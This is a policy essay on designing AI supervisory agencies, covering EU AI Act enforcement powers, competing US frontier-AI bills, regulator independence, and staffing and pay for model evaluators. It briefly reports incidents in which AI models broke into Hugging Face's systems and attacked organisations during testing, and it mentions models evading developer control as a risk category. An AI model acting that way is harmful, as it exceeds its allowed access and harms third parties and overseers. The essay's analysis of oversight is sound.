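# Designing national AI supervisory agencies with technical capacity and independence

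## What overseeing a frontier AI developer requires

An AI supervisor is a public body that checks whether companies follow AI rules and can act when they do not. Most of the companies it deals with are ordinary ones, such as a bank that scores loan applicants by algorithm or a firm that sells recruitment software. A handful, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires every member state to have at least one supervisor. Spain created a new agency, AESIA, while some other governments used existing regulators, such as the telecoms regulator in Lithuania and the consumer protection regulator in Latvia.

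Other public bodies also deal with AI. A ministry makes policy and drafts laws, which a supervisor then applies to particular companies. The politician in charge of the ministry may also want to attract AI investment. A standards body writes technical specifications, usually in committees where industry has seats. It cannot investigate or fine anyone, but its work can carry legal weight. In the EU, for example, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. An AI security institute (some countries call theirs a safety institute) tests advanced models for a government. The UK's is the best known. These institutes usually have no power to compel or punish developers, so they depend largely on what developers agree to show them. In practice, the roles of these bodies overlap. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI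 Act* lists a minister as Ireland's national contact point.

### One model release, step by step

When a developer finishes a new model, tests it and says it is safe to release, the agency overseeing the developer has to obtain the evidence, judge it and respond. In the EU, that agency is the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the legal term for models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products. Developers of the most capable of these, models "with systemic risk", have extra duties such as risk assessment. A developer does not need the Office's permission to release a model, so the model may be in wide use before officials have read anything about it.

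Supervisors start gathering evidence by requesting documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documentation that a developer must already keep, plus anything else it needs to judge compliance. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The documents should include a Safety and Security Framework if the developer follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must describe who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides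 assurance, so officials at least know whom to question. Officials can also learn from companies that build on a model, which can complain to the Commission, and from insiders, who can use a whistleblower tool.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from a scientific panel of outside experts. It must first consult the European AI Board, where each member state has one representative. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testing can cover source code, model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, with any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer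 to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and prepare the model for them. If the Commission appoints independent experts to do the testing, it must consider their ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months.

Even with this access, the agency must still interpret the results. If a model fails to help a tester plan a cyberattack, it may be unable to do so, or the tester may have given up too early. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating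 them. This would help, but the agency would still need staff who can recognise a bad choice.

A supervisor needs powers to act on what it finds. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer mitigate a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make binding. In urgent cases, where the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and a prima facie breach of the Act, it can order interim measures that keep a model off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

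### Why the developer starts ahead

By the time the agency examines a model, the developer has worked with it for months. One way to narrow this gap in knowledge is embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work within the company for an extended period with access close to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, treats as open whether such evaluators should see internal-only models and incident records, on what grounds a developer may redact their reports, and who would certify the evaluators. Developers also want to hire the people who could do this work well, at salaries that public pay scales rarely approach.

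Developers also benefit from delay. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic has said that its model Claude attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, and according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, it was still assessing the replies in early December. Some of the delay is justified. The Office's powers began only in August, and the Act exempts research activities, so lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This dispute also affects the imagined release, because much of what an agency would want to know about a model happens before anyone outside the company can use it.

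Oversight is also harder because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the United States. Amendments made in 2026 let AI Office officials enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only within the Union. The power is also limited to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots; the articles on models contain no right of entry. To examine anything in California, the Commission depends on the company to send it or provide remote access, and can threaten a fine if the company refuses.

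### The EU's two levels

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note by the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act's enforcement as a hybrid. National authorities supervise AI systems on their own markets, while the Commission alone, through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models. Each member state needs two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems once they are on the market, and it can obtain documentation, datasets and source code, order corrections and impose fines. *The AI Act* (Zenner, 2024) counts 88 responsibilities for the national level in the original text.

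The 2026 amendments expanded the AI Office's supervisory role relative to that of national authorities. Under the revised text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office is also the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and of AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several kinds of system in the first category: those related to products under existing EU safety laws, those for critical infrastructure, those provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions, and those for the administration of justice.

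The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI built it on its own model. If a Spanish firm builds a recruitment tool on that model, the Spanish authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the Spanish authority cannot complete an investigation because OpenAI holds information it needs, it can send a reasoned request to the Office, which then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. If the Spanish authority suspects that OpenAI's own product breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

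This changes what one can fairly expect of a national agency inside the EU, which mostly deals with frontier developers indirectly, through products that other firms make with their models. A country outside the EU has no higher-level regulator to rely on, so its agency would have to do everything in the imagined release itself.

### What Article 70 demands of national authorities

Article 70 of the Act sets general requirements for national authorities, including brief ones on independence. Authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must refrain from anything incompatible with their duties. The European Commission's *Article 70* contains no rule on who appoints the head of the authority, how long that person serves, on what grounds a government may dismiss them, or whether a minister may give instructions. Stricter requirements apply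 in some fields. According to Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, an authority must be "fully independent" where AI is used for biometrics, law enforcement, migration, border control or justice. For these fields, which do not include frontier AI development, Zenner notes that a state has to choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.

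Member states must give their authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". The authorities must have enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Governments must reassess these needs every year. By 2 August 2025, and every two years thereafter, they must report to the Commission on the authorities' resources and say whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board for discussion and possible recommendations. The article sets no minimum headcount or budget, and each government is the first to assess whether the resources it provides are adequate.

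In Article 70, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced only paragraph 8, extending its provision on guidance for smaller companies to somewhat larger firms. The law also requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so those who negotiate the EU budget still decide how much it gets. It did not give the Office an independence clause like the one in Article 70, which binds national authorities. The Office supervises frontier developers but remains part of the Commission.

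### Four tests for any agency

Since the legal text leaves so much open, it makes sense to judge an agency by what it can do in a case like the imagined release. Four tests cover the work:

1. Can the agency get information a developer would rather keep?
2. Can it check that information with its own experts?
3. Can it decide against the developer?
4. Can it make the decision hold?

An agency has adequate access to information if it has obtained, by asking, unfavorable material that the developer had not published, such as a failed safety test or an incident record. Its access is inadequate if its files hold only published reports and voluntary briefings, or if its requests go unanswered without consequence. Outsiders can rarely see those files, but they can ask how many requests the agency sent, how many the companies answered in full, and how long that took. An agency that will not release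 even those figures invites suspicion.

The best sign of an agency's expertise is a result the developer did not already have, such as a different answer from rerunning a test or a finding from a test the company had not thought of. An assessment that paraphrases the developer's own safety report fails, regardless of length. Hired experts can count towards a pass, provided the agency chose them and has someone on staff who could tell if they were wrong.

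An agency's decisions are harder to interpret as evidence of independence. A single order that a developer openly opposed is good evidence, and it is stronger if a minister opposed the order too. But an agency with no such orders may simply supervise companies that follow the rules. The useful cases are those where the agency's own staff found a fault, because one can then check how their superiors responded. Binding commitments are ambiguous, since a settlement may fix the problem quickly or may be a way to drop the case without saying so.

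An agency's decision holds if the developer changes or withdraws the model, pays the fine, and does not repeat the conduct. It fails if a court annuls it, a minister reverses it, or the company carries on regardless. The outcome can take years to become clear. In the EU, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines on AI systems, so the announcement of a large fine is little evidence that the decision will hold.

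The tests also distinguish supervisors from related bodies. A security institute on good terms with a developer may check a model expertly and get much of the information it requests, but it has no power to make decisions against the developer.

### Why "predicts" is a strong word

Nobody can yet say with much confidence which design choices predict that an AI supervisor will succeed, because there are few supervisors and they are young. In March 2026, Marcelin found contact points for only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list, and by December 2026 the AI Office had held its enforcement powers over models for four months. The EU will in time offer a decent comparison of the many national designs under Article 70, but we will learn little from it about how those designs cope with frontier developers, because the AI Office supervises frontier models.

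Even with more agencies and more years of data, selection would be a problem. Countries that protect an agency's head from dismissal may also have strong courts, a well-paid civil service and politicians who tend to leave regulators alone, and any of these could explain better supervision. A government that copied only the dismissal rule might see little improvement. Research on older regulators, such as those for banks or energy networks, covers more cases over longer periods and can sometimes compare an agency before and after a reform. But applying its findings to AI assumes that a frontier developer is similar enough to a bank or an energy network.

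## Deciding whom the agency supervises and with what powers

The quickest way for a government to get an AI supervisor is to give the job to an existing agency, as Lithuania did with its telecoms regulator. Such an agency already has offices and lawyers, and courts have already examined its powers. Two American proposals apply the same idea to frontier developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a testing programme in the Department of Energy, mandatory for developers above a set amount of computing power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies. The Department of Energy is a reasonable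 choice because its national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and employ people who work on weapons secrets. Homeland Security has cybersecurity staff, but a department that does not routinely examine models will struggle to judge when one should be shut down.

An existing regulator is also likely to treat AI as a secondary duty. The head of a telecoms regulator, for example, is responsible first for phone networks and will tend to assign the best engineers to them.

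Britain decided in 2023 not to create an AI regulator and instead asked its existing regulators to apply five shared principles in their own fields. This makes sense for products with one use, since a medical regulator already knows what a dangerous diagnostic error looks like. It works badly for a frontier model, which a hospital, a bank and a school may all use. Each regulator sees only the products in its own field, and none has much reason to pay for specialists who could examine the underlying model. A model may also be able to help with a cyberattack while it is still on the developer's own servers, before it belongs to any sector.

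That gap is the main argument for a new agency. One body can pool the few specialists a government manages to hire, and the public knows whom to blame. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the most far-reaching version, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

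Some people oppose creating a new agency. A new body spends its first years hiring and writing procedures, and AI changes a great deal in that time. Firms that already have a regulator would get a second one. An agency that supervises a very small industry may also come to depend on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, so an official who falls out with one loses about a fifth of the possible employers in the field. Opponents add that victims can already sue a company whose product harms them. This is their best point, but courts act after the harm, and a victim's lawyer can only demand the safety records that the developer kept. The institute regards liability as the backstop that would give a developer's other obligations consequences, which seems right.

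On balance, sector regulators can supervise a firm that sells recruitment software, but frontier developers need one body with enough specialists to examine a model. Whether that body is new probably matters less than whether a law creates it and provides for its staff. The US testing centre in the Commerce Department, long known as CAISI and more recently as CAISSI, exists because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. Even a statute can grant powers without properly establishing the body that will use them. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers, would have given the Commerce Secretary licensing and emergency powers, yet a LessWrong essay on the bill is titled *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing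 Office*.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The July bill uses computing power to determine which companies are supervised. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later substantial modifications (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a training run, so supervision can begin before the model exists. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold.

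If the threshold is a number of training operations, a developer knows in advance whether a run will cross it and has little room to argue about it afterwards. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. As chips get cheaper, more companies cross it, including some whose models are unremarkable by then. As training methods improve, a developer can build a dangerous model without crossing it. A sensible mandate lets the agency, like the European Commission, change the threshold and add a particular model when test results justify it.

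### National or supranational supervision

A frontier developer can release a model in a hundred countries on the same day, but few of them employ anyone who could examine it. A supranational supervisor pools the experts and sends the developer one request for documents instead of thirty. It also makes it harder for the developer to pressure governments by threatening to withhold a product from the strictest ones. These are good reasons for the EU's choice to supervise models in Brussels. The main drawback is that the supervisor is far from the company. The developer's home government can send officials to the company's offices and holds the classified knowledge needed to judge, for example, whether a model's advice on a weapon would work.

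Aviation offers a middle course. The country that hosts an aircraft manufacturer certifies its planes, and other countries mostly accept the certificate but keep the right to ground the planes. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the US regulator did. Similarly, a country with no frontier developer of its own could normally rely on testing by the regulator in the developer's home country. It would keep the legal power to take a model off its own market, and employ a few specialists who could judge when to use that power.

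The same argument goes on inside the United States. California passed its own frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how the state applies it to affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the July version of the act would have overridden new state laws on third-party auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosures. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft in the Senate that would also have overridden state AI laws. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that month asking for a federal minimum that states could build on. They have the better case while the federal agency is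 untried, because state law would be the only other check if Washington did nothing.

### When one body promotes and polices an industry

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible both for encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and for licensing those stations as safe. By the early 1970s critics were arguing, including at long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, that promotion was distorting safety decisions. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its licensing staff moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission in January 1975, and its research and promotional work went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

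The split ended the formal conflict of interest, since nobody at the new regulator had a reactor programme to defend, but the same people carried on with much the same rules. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, under John Kemeny, found traces of the old promotional attitude in the regulator's practice and found it too preoccupied with licensing plants to give safety the attention it needed. More recently, critics have complained that the regulator is too restrictive. A regulator with no stake in nuclear power gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it has little reason to consider what is lost when it refuses a plant. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy.

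The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, had a similar conflict that involved revenue. It leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting a spill that lasted almost three months. Within a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the department to divide the service into a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a revenue office.

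After the reorganisation, safety inspectors no longer worked for an agency that also depended on leasing. This did not by itself make them better at judging deepwater drilling, where the industry had advanced faster than its regulators and paid far higher salaries. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The leasing and safety bureaus still answered to the same secretary, who wanted oil production as well as safe rigs.

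Both splits were worth making, but neither gave the regulator skills it lacked, and a new name did little to change habits. The lesson applies to Washington, where the main bills would all put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) were reporting informally to a White House office. This suggests that the centre's staff would find it hard to hold back a model that the White House wanted released, though it does not prove that anyone softened a test result. Spain's agency also combines supervision with promotional duties. If a legislature cannot avoid combining the two, it can at least make sure that whoever decides on a model has no targets for attracting investment.

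### The powers on offer

A legislature can give a frontier supervisor six main powers. The table sets each against the four tests.

| Power | Test it serves | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Getting information | Knowing what to ask for, and a penalty for false or late answers |
| Enter premises | Getting information, above all records that a request missed | Premises inside the agency's territory |
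| Test before release | Getting information and checking it | Expert staff, computing power and full access to the model |
| Block release | Deciding against the developer and making the decision hold | Legal grounds the agency can prove in time |
| Limit training | Deciding against the developer at an earlier stage | Knowledge of training runs before they start |
| Fine | Making the decision hold, and backing up demands for information | An amount the company would notice |

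None of these powers gives the agency expertise, and they work only in combination. An agency that can demand documents but cannot block anything is like a security institute with better access to documents. If it can block but not investigate, it will either never use that power or use it on the basis of rumour.

The size of fines varies enormously. The Washington Examiner reported that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. A frontier developer could treat that as a minor running cost, but the EU's ceiling of 3% of global turnover rises with the company's revenue and is harder to absorb.

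Limits on training are the least familiar. An agency could cap the computing power used for a run, cap how fast a model's capabilities may grow, or require people to stay involved in research that AI systems would otherwise do alone. The cap on computing power is the easiest to check, because computing use shows up in chip purchases and electricity bills, but a developer can get around it by finding a more efficient method. A cap on capability growth addresses the real concern, but there is no agreed unit for measuring that growth. The developer would probably end up choosing the measure that the agency used to check its compliance.

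### The American bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were under discussion in Congress at the start of December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three bills. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises its clauses.

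| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent evaluators on a Commerce Department register, whom developers may pay |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government-set safety standards | No general approval |
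| Power to block | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once | Only for an imminent risk of mass harm from listed causes |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force | Some lose their effect |

The revised FRONTIER Act gives the agency the least to enforce. The government could stop a dangerous model, but without a federal standard it would have to argue each time about what counts as dangerous, probably with little time to do so.

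MONITOR moves the burden to the developer, who cannot release a model until the government approves it. This makes it much easier to decide against a company, since officials only have to withhold approval. The weakness is that outside organisations would do the verification, so the agency could end up approving models based on reports it cannot evaluate.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all four tests. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal as well as external deployment, so they would see unflattering results while the developer was still deciding what to do about them. The testing centre could require companies to respect "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers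 liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and describe the bill as a minimum that states could exceed. The big problem is that most measures would start only after 18 months, while the emergency power would start almost immediately. In the meantime, the Commerce Secretary could halt models without the examiners who are supposed to identify which ones to halt.

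Anthropic's draft would allow an AI model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The risk would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

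An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that the company had promoted since June. Narrow grounds have the advantage of making it harder for an administration to hold up a model because it dislikes the company. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Much of the problem is the word "imminent". A model that has just failed a safety test may be months from hurting anyone, and by the time the harm is imminent the developer may have released it.

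Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. The clauses may change, but the disagreements over who tests and who has to prove what will remain.

### Approval before release

The US government already has something close to pre-release approval, without a law behind it. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary government review of frontier models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, questions how voluntary this was. Senators told the administration in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) that a predictable process needs a statute. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once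 advocated licensing, before policy shifted towards having developers publish safety frameworks.

Opponents of pre-release approval usually object first to the delay. A model that waits three months for approval loses much of its commercial life, and users lose whatever benefit it would have brought in that time. One reply is to set a deadline like the one in American merger control, where companies notify the government of a large deal and can normally complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information. Under a similar rule, a developer could release a model if the agency did not respond in time. This would push the agency to act promptly, but if it were short of staff, models would be released before it had finished reviewing them.

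Lack of staff is a separate objection. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that one proposed gate would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A gate without testers may be worse than none, because the company can point to the approval when something goes wrong. But the institute also thought that, because there are so few frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

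Approval at public release can also come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, before such approval would have been required. The SAFE AI Act calls for testing before internal deployment too, but it can be hard to say when a company has "deployed" a model that its own researchers have been using in unfinished versions for weeks.

Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that the auditing and data-sharing rules in the earlier FRONTIER draft could put trade secrets at risk. Others fear that licensing protects the companies that can afford it. A high threshold largely addresses this concern today, since any company that can pay for a run of 10²⁶ operations can also afford the paperwork, but it will do so less well as computing gets cheaper. Foreign developers are harder to supervise because they can publish a model's weights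 for anyone to download without seeking U.S. approval. Yet prior approval is most useful for downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

The risk of political abuse is the hardest objection to answer. A government that must approve every model can make a company wait for reasons unrelated to safety. Supporters of licensing reply that a statute can require published grounds, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal. The informal American practice guarantees none of these, so the objection applies more strongly to it than to a well-drafted law.

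### Questions to put to any mandate

- Which companies would the law cover tomorrow, by name, and who can move the threshold?
- Does a statute create the office, or could a minister close it?
- Does the official who decides on a model also answer for investment or growth?
- Can the agency see models that the developer uses internally and has not released?
- If the agency has not replied by the deadline, does the release go ahead?
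- Must the developer show that the model is safe enough, or must the agency prove that it is dangerous, and how imminent must the danger be?
- Which powers start on the first day, and will anyone be there who knows how to use them?
- If the agency fails to act, can a state or another country still do so?
- Who pays if an approved model causes harm?

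## Hiring and keeping technical staff

An agency needs staff who know how to use its powers, including which documents to demand and which releases to block. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff to enforce the AI Act during 2027, lists ten kinds of technology specialist as well as lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Very few people could fill more than two or three of those roles.

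The central skill is model evaluation, which means designing tests of what a model can do and interpreting the results. Evaluators need subject knowledge as well as computing skills, since a person who tests whether a model would help someone make a pathogen has to recognise a correct answer. Machine-learning engineers build the software that runs the tests and fix it when it breaks on a developer's systems. Security specialists try to defeat a model's safeguards (red-teaming) and protect any unpublished findings the agency holds. Lawyers draft requests for information and defend decisions in court. Investigators work out who in a company knew about a problem and when. An agency also needs to notice when companies miss deadlines, because otherwise it in effect grants them extensions. The Commission wants operations staff to track these deadlines and flag inconsistencies.

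### How many people three releases need

Suppose an agency reviews three major model releases a year. There is no settled staffing standard for this work, so the assumptions here are rough guesses that a designer should replace with better ones:

- Each review covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, with two evaluators per area so that one can check the other.
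- Three red-teamers, two engineers and a team leader join them, which makes 14 people.
- A review lasts ten weeks: two to read the developer's documents and prepare, six to test, and two to write up the results and deal with the developer's reply.
- After leave, sickness and training, a full-time employee works about 42 weeks a year.
- Half of that time goes on reviews. The rest goes on replacing outdated tests, checking updates to released models and responding to incidents.

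One review then takes 140 person-weeks, and three reviews take 420. Each person can give 21 weeks a year, so the agency needs 20 people. If 15% of staff leave each year and each replacement takes a year to find and train, three posts are empty at any time, so the agency needs 23 posts in total.

The average understates the staff needed when reviews overlap. If two developers release models in the same month, the two reviews need 28 people, and an agency with 20 must either cut tests or borrow eight specialists at short notice. The estimate depends most on the assumption that staff spend half of each year free of reviews. If they spent three-quarters of their time on reviews, 14 people could cover all three releases, but their tests would soon be out of date.

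An agency that deals with five developers and has two enforcement cases open at once might need about 40 people in all:

| Skill | Posts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation, including team leaders | 15 | The calculation for three releases |
| Red-teaming | 5 | The same calculation |
| Machine-learning engineering | 3 | The same calculation |
| Information security | 2 | Minimum for cover during absences |
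| Law | 6 | Three per case |
| Investigation | 4 | Two per case |
| Operations | 5 | One per developer |

### What the same people earn elsewhere

Two job notices from 2026 are fairly comparable because both are for people who probe advanced models for dangerous weaknesses. The salary range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* is $320,000 to $850,000. Most offers under the UK AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* notice fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

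The EU AI Office has two pay scales. In May 2025 it advertised posts for temporary administrators at grades AD5 to AD12 (European Commission, 2025). Its 2026 call offers only contract posts, which pay much less. The *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists basic salaries for both. The table assumes that the AI Office places contract specialists by experience in the same way as the European Defence Agency (*Remuneration*, 2025). The table also includes The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which advertised for a security researcher in June 2026.

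| Employer and post | Annual salary | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, red team | $320,000–$850,000 | $320,000–$850,000 |
| AI Office, temporary administrator | €74,000–€175,000 | $87,000–$207,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, red team | £65,000–£145,000 | $88,000–$196,000 |
| UK civil service, base pay for the same grades | £39,850–£74,605 | $54,000–$101,000 |
| AI Office, contract specialist | €53,000–€77,000 | $63,000–$91,000 |
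| Alan Turing Institute, security researcher | £45,505–£51,465 | $61,000–$69,000 |

The dollar figures use autumn 2025 exchange rates, and the EU figures are for the first step of each grade. EU staff are better off than the table suggests because they pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, and many get an allowance for moving abroad. A researcher at the top of the UK institute's range would earn over 60% more at the bottom of Anthropic's, before counting any shares.

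Financial regulators have paid less than the private sector for decades. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) reports that US financial regulators who left government earned an average of about $135,000 before leaving and nearly $300,000 afterwards, including bonuses. An AI agency that paid half of what its staff could earn elsewhere would therefore have a similar pay gap. The AI Office's contract scale is well below that level.

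Closing the pay gap would be cheap for an agency of this size. Paying all 23 people in the example $320,000 would cost about $7.4 million a year, roughly $4 million more than paying them the UK institute's mid-level salary. The difficulty is political, because in most countries an evaluator earning $320,000 would be paid more than the head of the agency and the minister responsible for it.

### Paying outside the normal scale

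The UK institute pays above the civil-service scale by adding a technical allowance to ordinary base pay. At the highest level, the £70,395 allowance nearly doubles the £74,605 base. The government can raise the allowance without renegotiating the pay of every other official in the same grade. The drawback for staff is that the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base.

Congress went further for American financial regulators. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of mortgage lenders failed, it let the main bank regulators exceed the general federal pay ceilings, but not the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. The SEC later complained that this gave the bank regulators a significant recruiting advantage. Congress's auditor, the GAO, surveyed 1,380 current and 336 former SEC staff and found that inadequate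 pay was the main reason people left (*Securities And Exchange Commission*, 2001). In 2002 Congress let the SEC exceed the ceilings too. Turnover fell from 15% in 2000 to 7.5% in 2005, according to a later update to the GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002).

Higher pay probably explains part of that fall. But the SEC also received a large budget increase in 2003 and permission to hire faster. In addition, 2000 was the end of the dot-com boom, when lawyers and accountants had unusually good offers elsewhere. A special pay scale can also move experts from one public body to another. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two AI Office employees moved to the UK institute in 2025.

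Some people would go beyond higher pay and reward regulators for results. Henderson and Tung argued for this after the financial crisis in *Pay for Regulator Performance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011), because they thought bank examiners on fixed salaries had too little reason to confront banks. Chen and colleagues studied a similar change at nine US financial agencies, which replaced nearly automatic raises with merit pay at different dates between 1981 and 2006. The researchers followed about 32,000 employees and compared each agency, for three years before and after its reform, mainly with agencies that had not yet changed.

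Merit pay raised voluntary departures by 43% to 57% relative to the average, or about four extra departures a year for every hundred staff. It also raised output in the agencies where this could be measured. Staff there were 63% more likely to work on at least one new regulatory document in a given year, though this does not measure the quality of the rules. Staff who left after a merit pay reform had starting salaries 53% higher in their new jobs than comparable leavers from other agencies. This may be because merit pay made them work harder or helped employers identify good staff.

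Departures rose most among staff who had few colleagues doing the same job in the same office, which left their managers little to compare them with. A frontier supervisor with two or three biology evaluators would have this problem to an extreme degree, so it should probably pay well and keep bonuses small. Chen and colleagues also estimate that higher government pay reduces turnover, and suggest that raising pay caps may work better than strengthening performance incentives.

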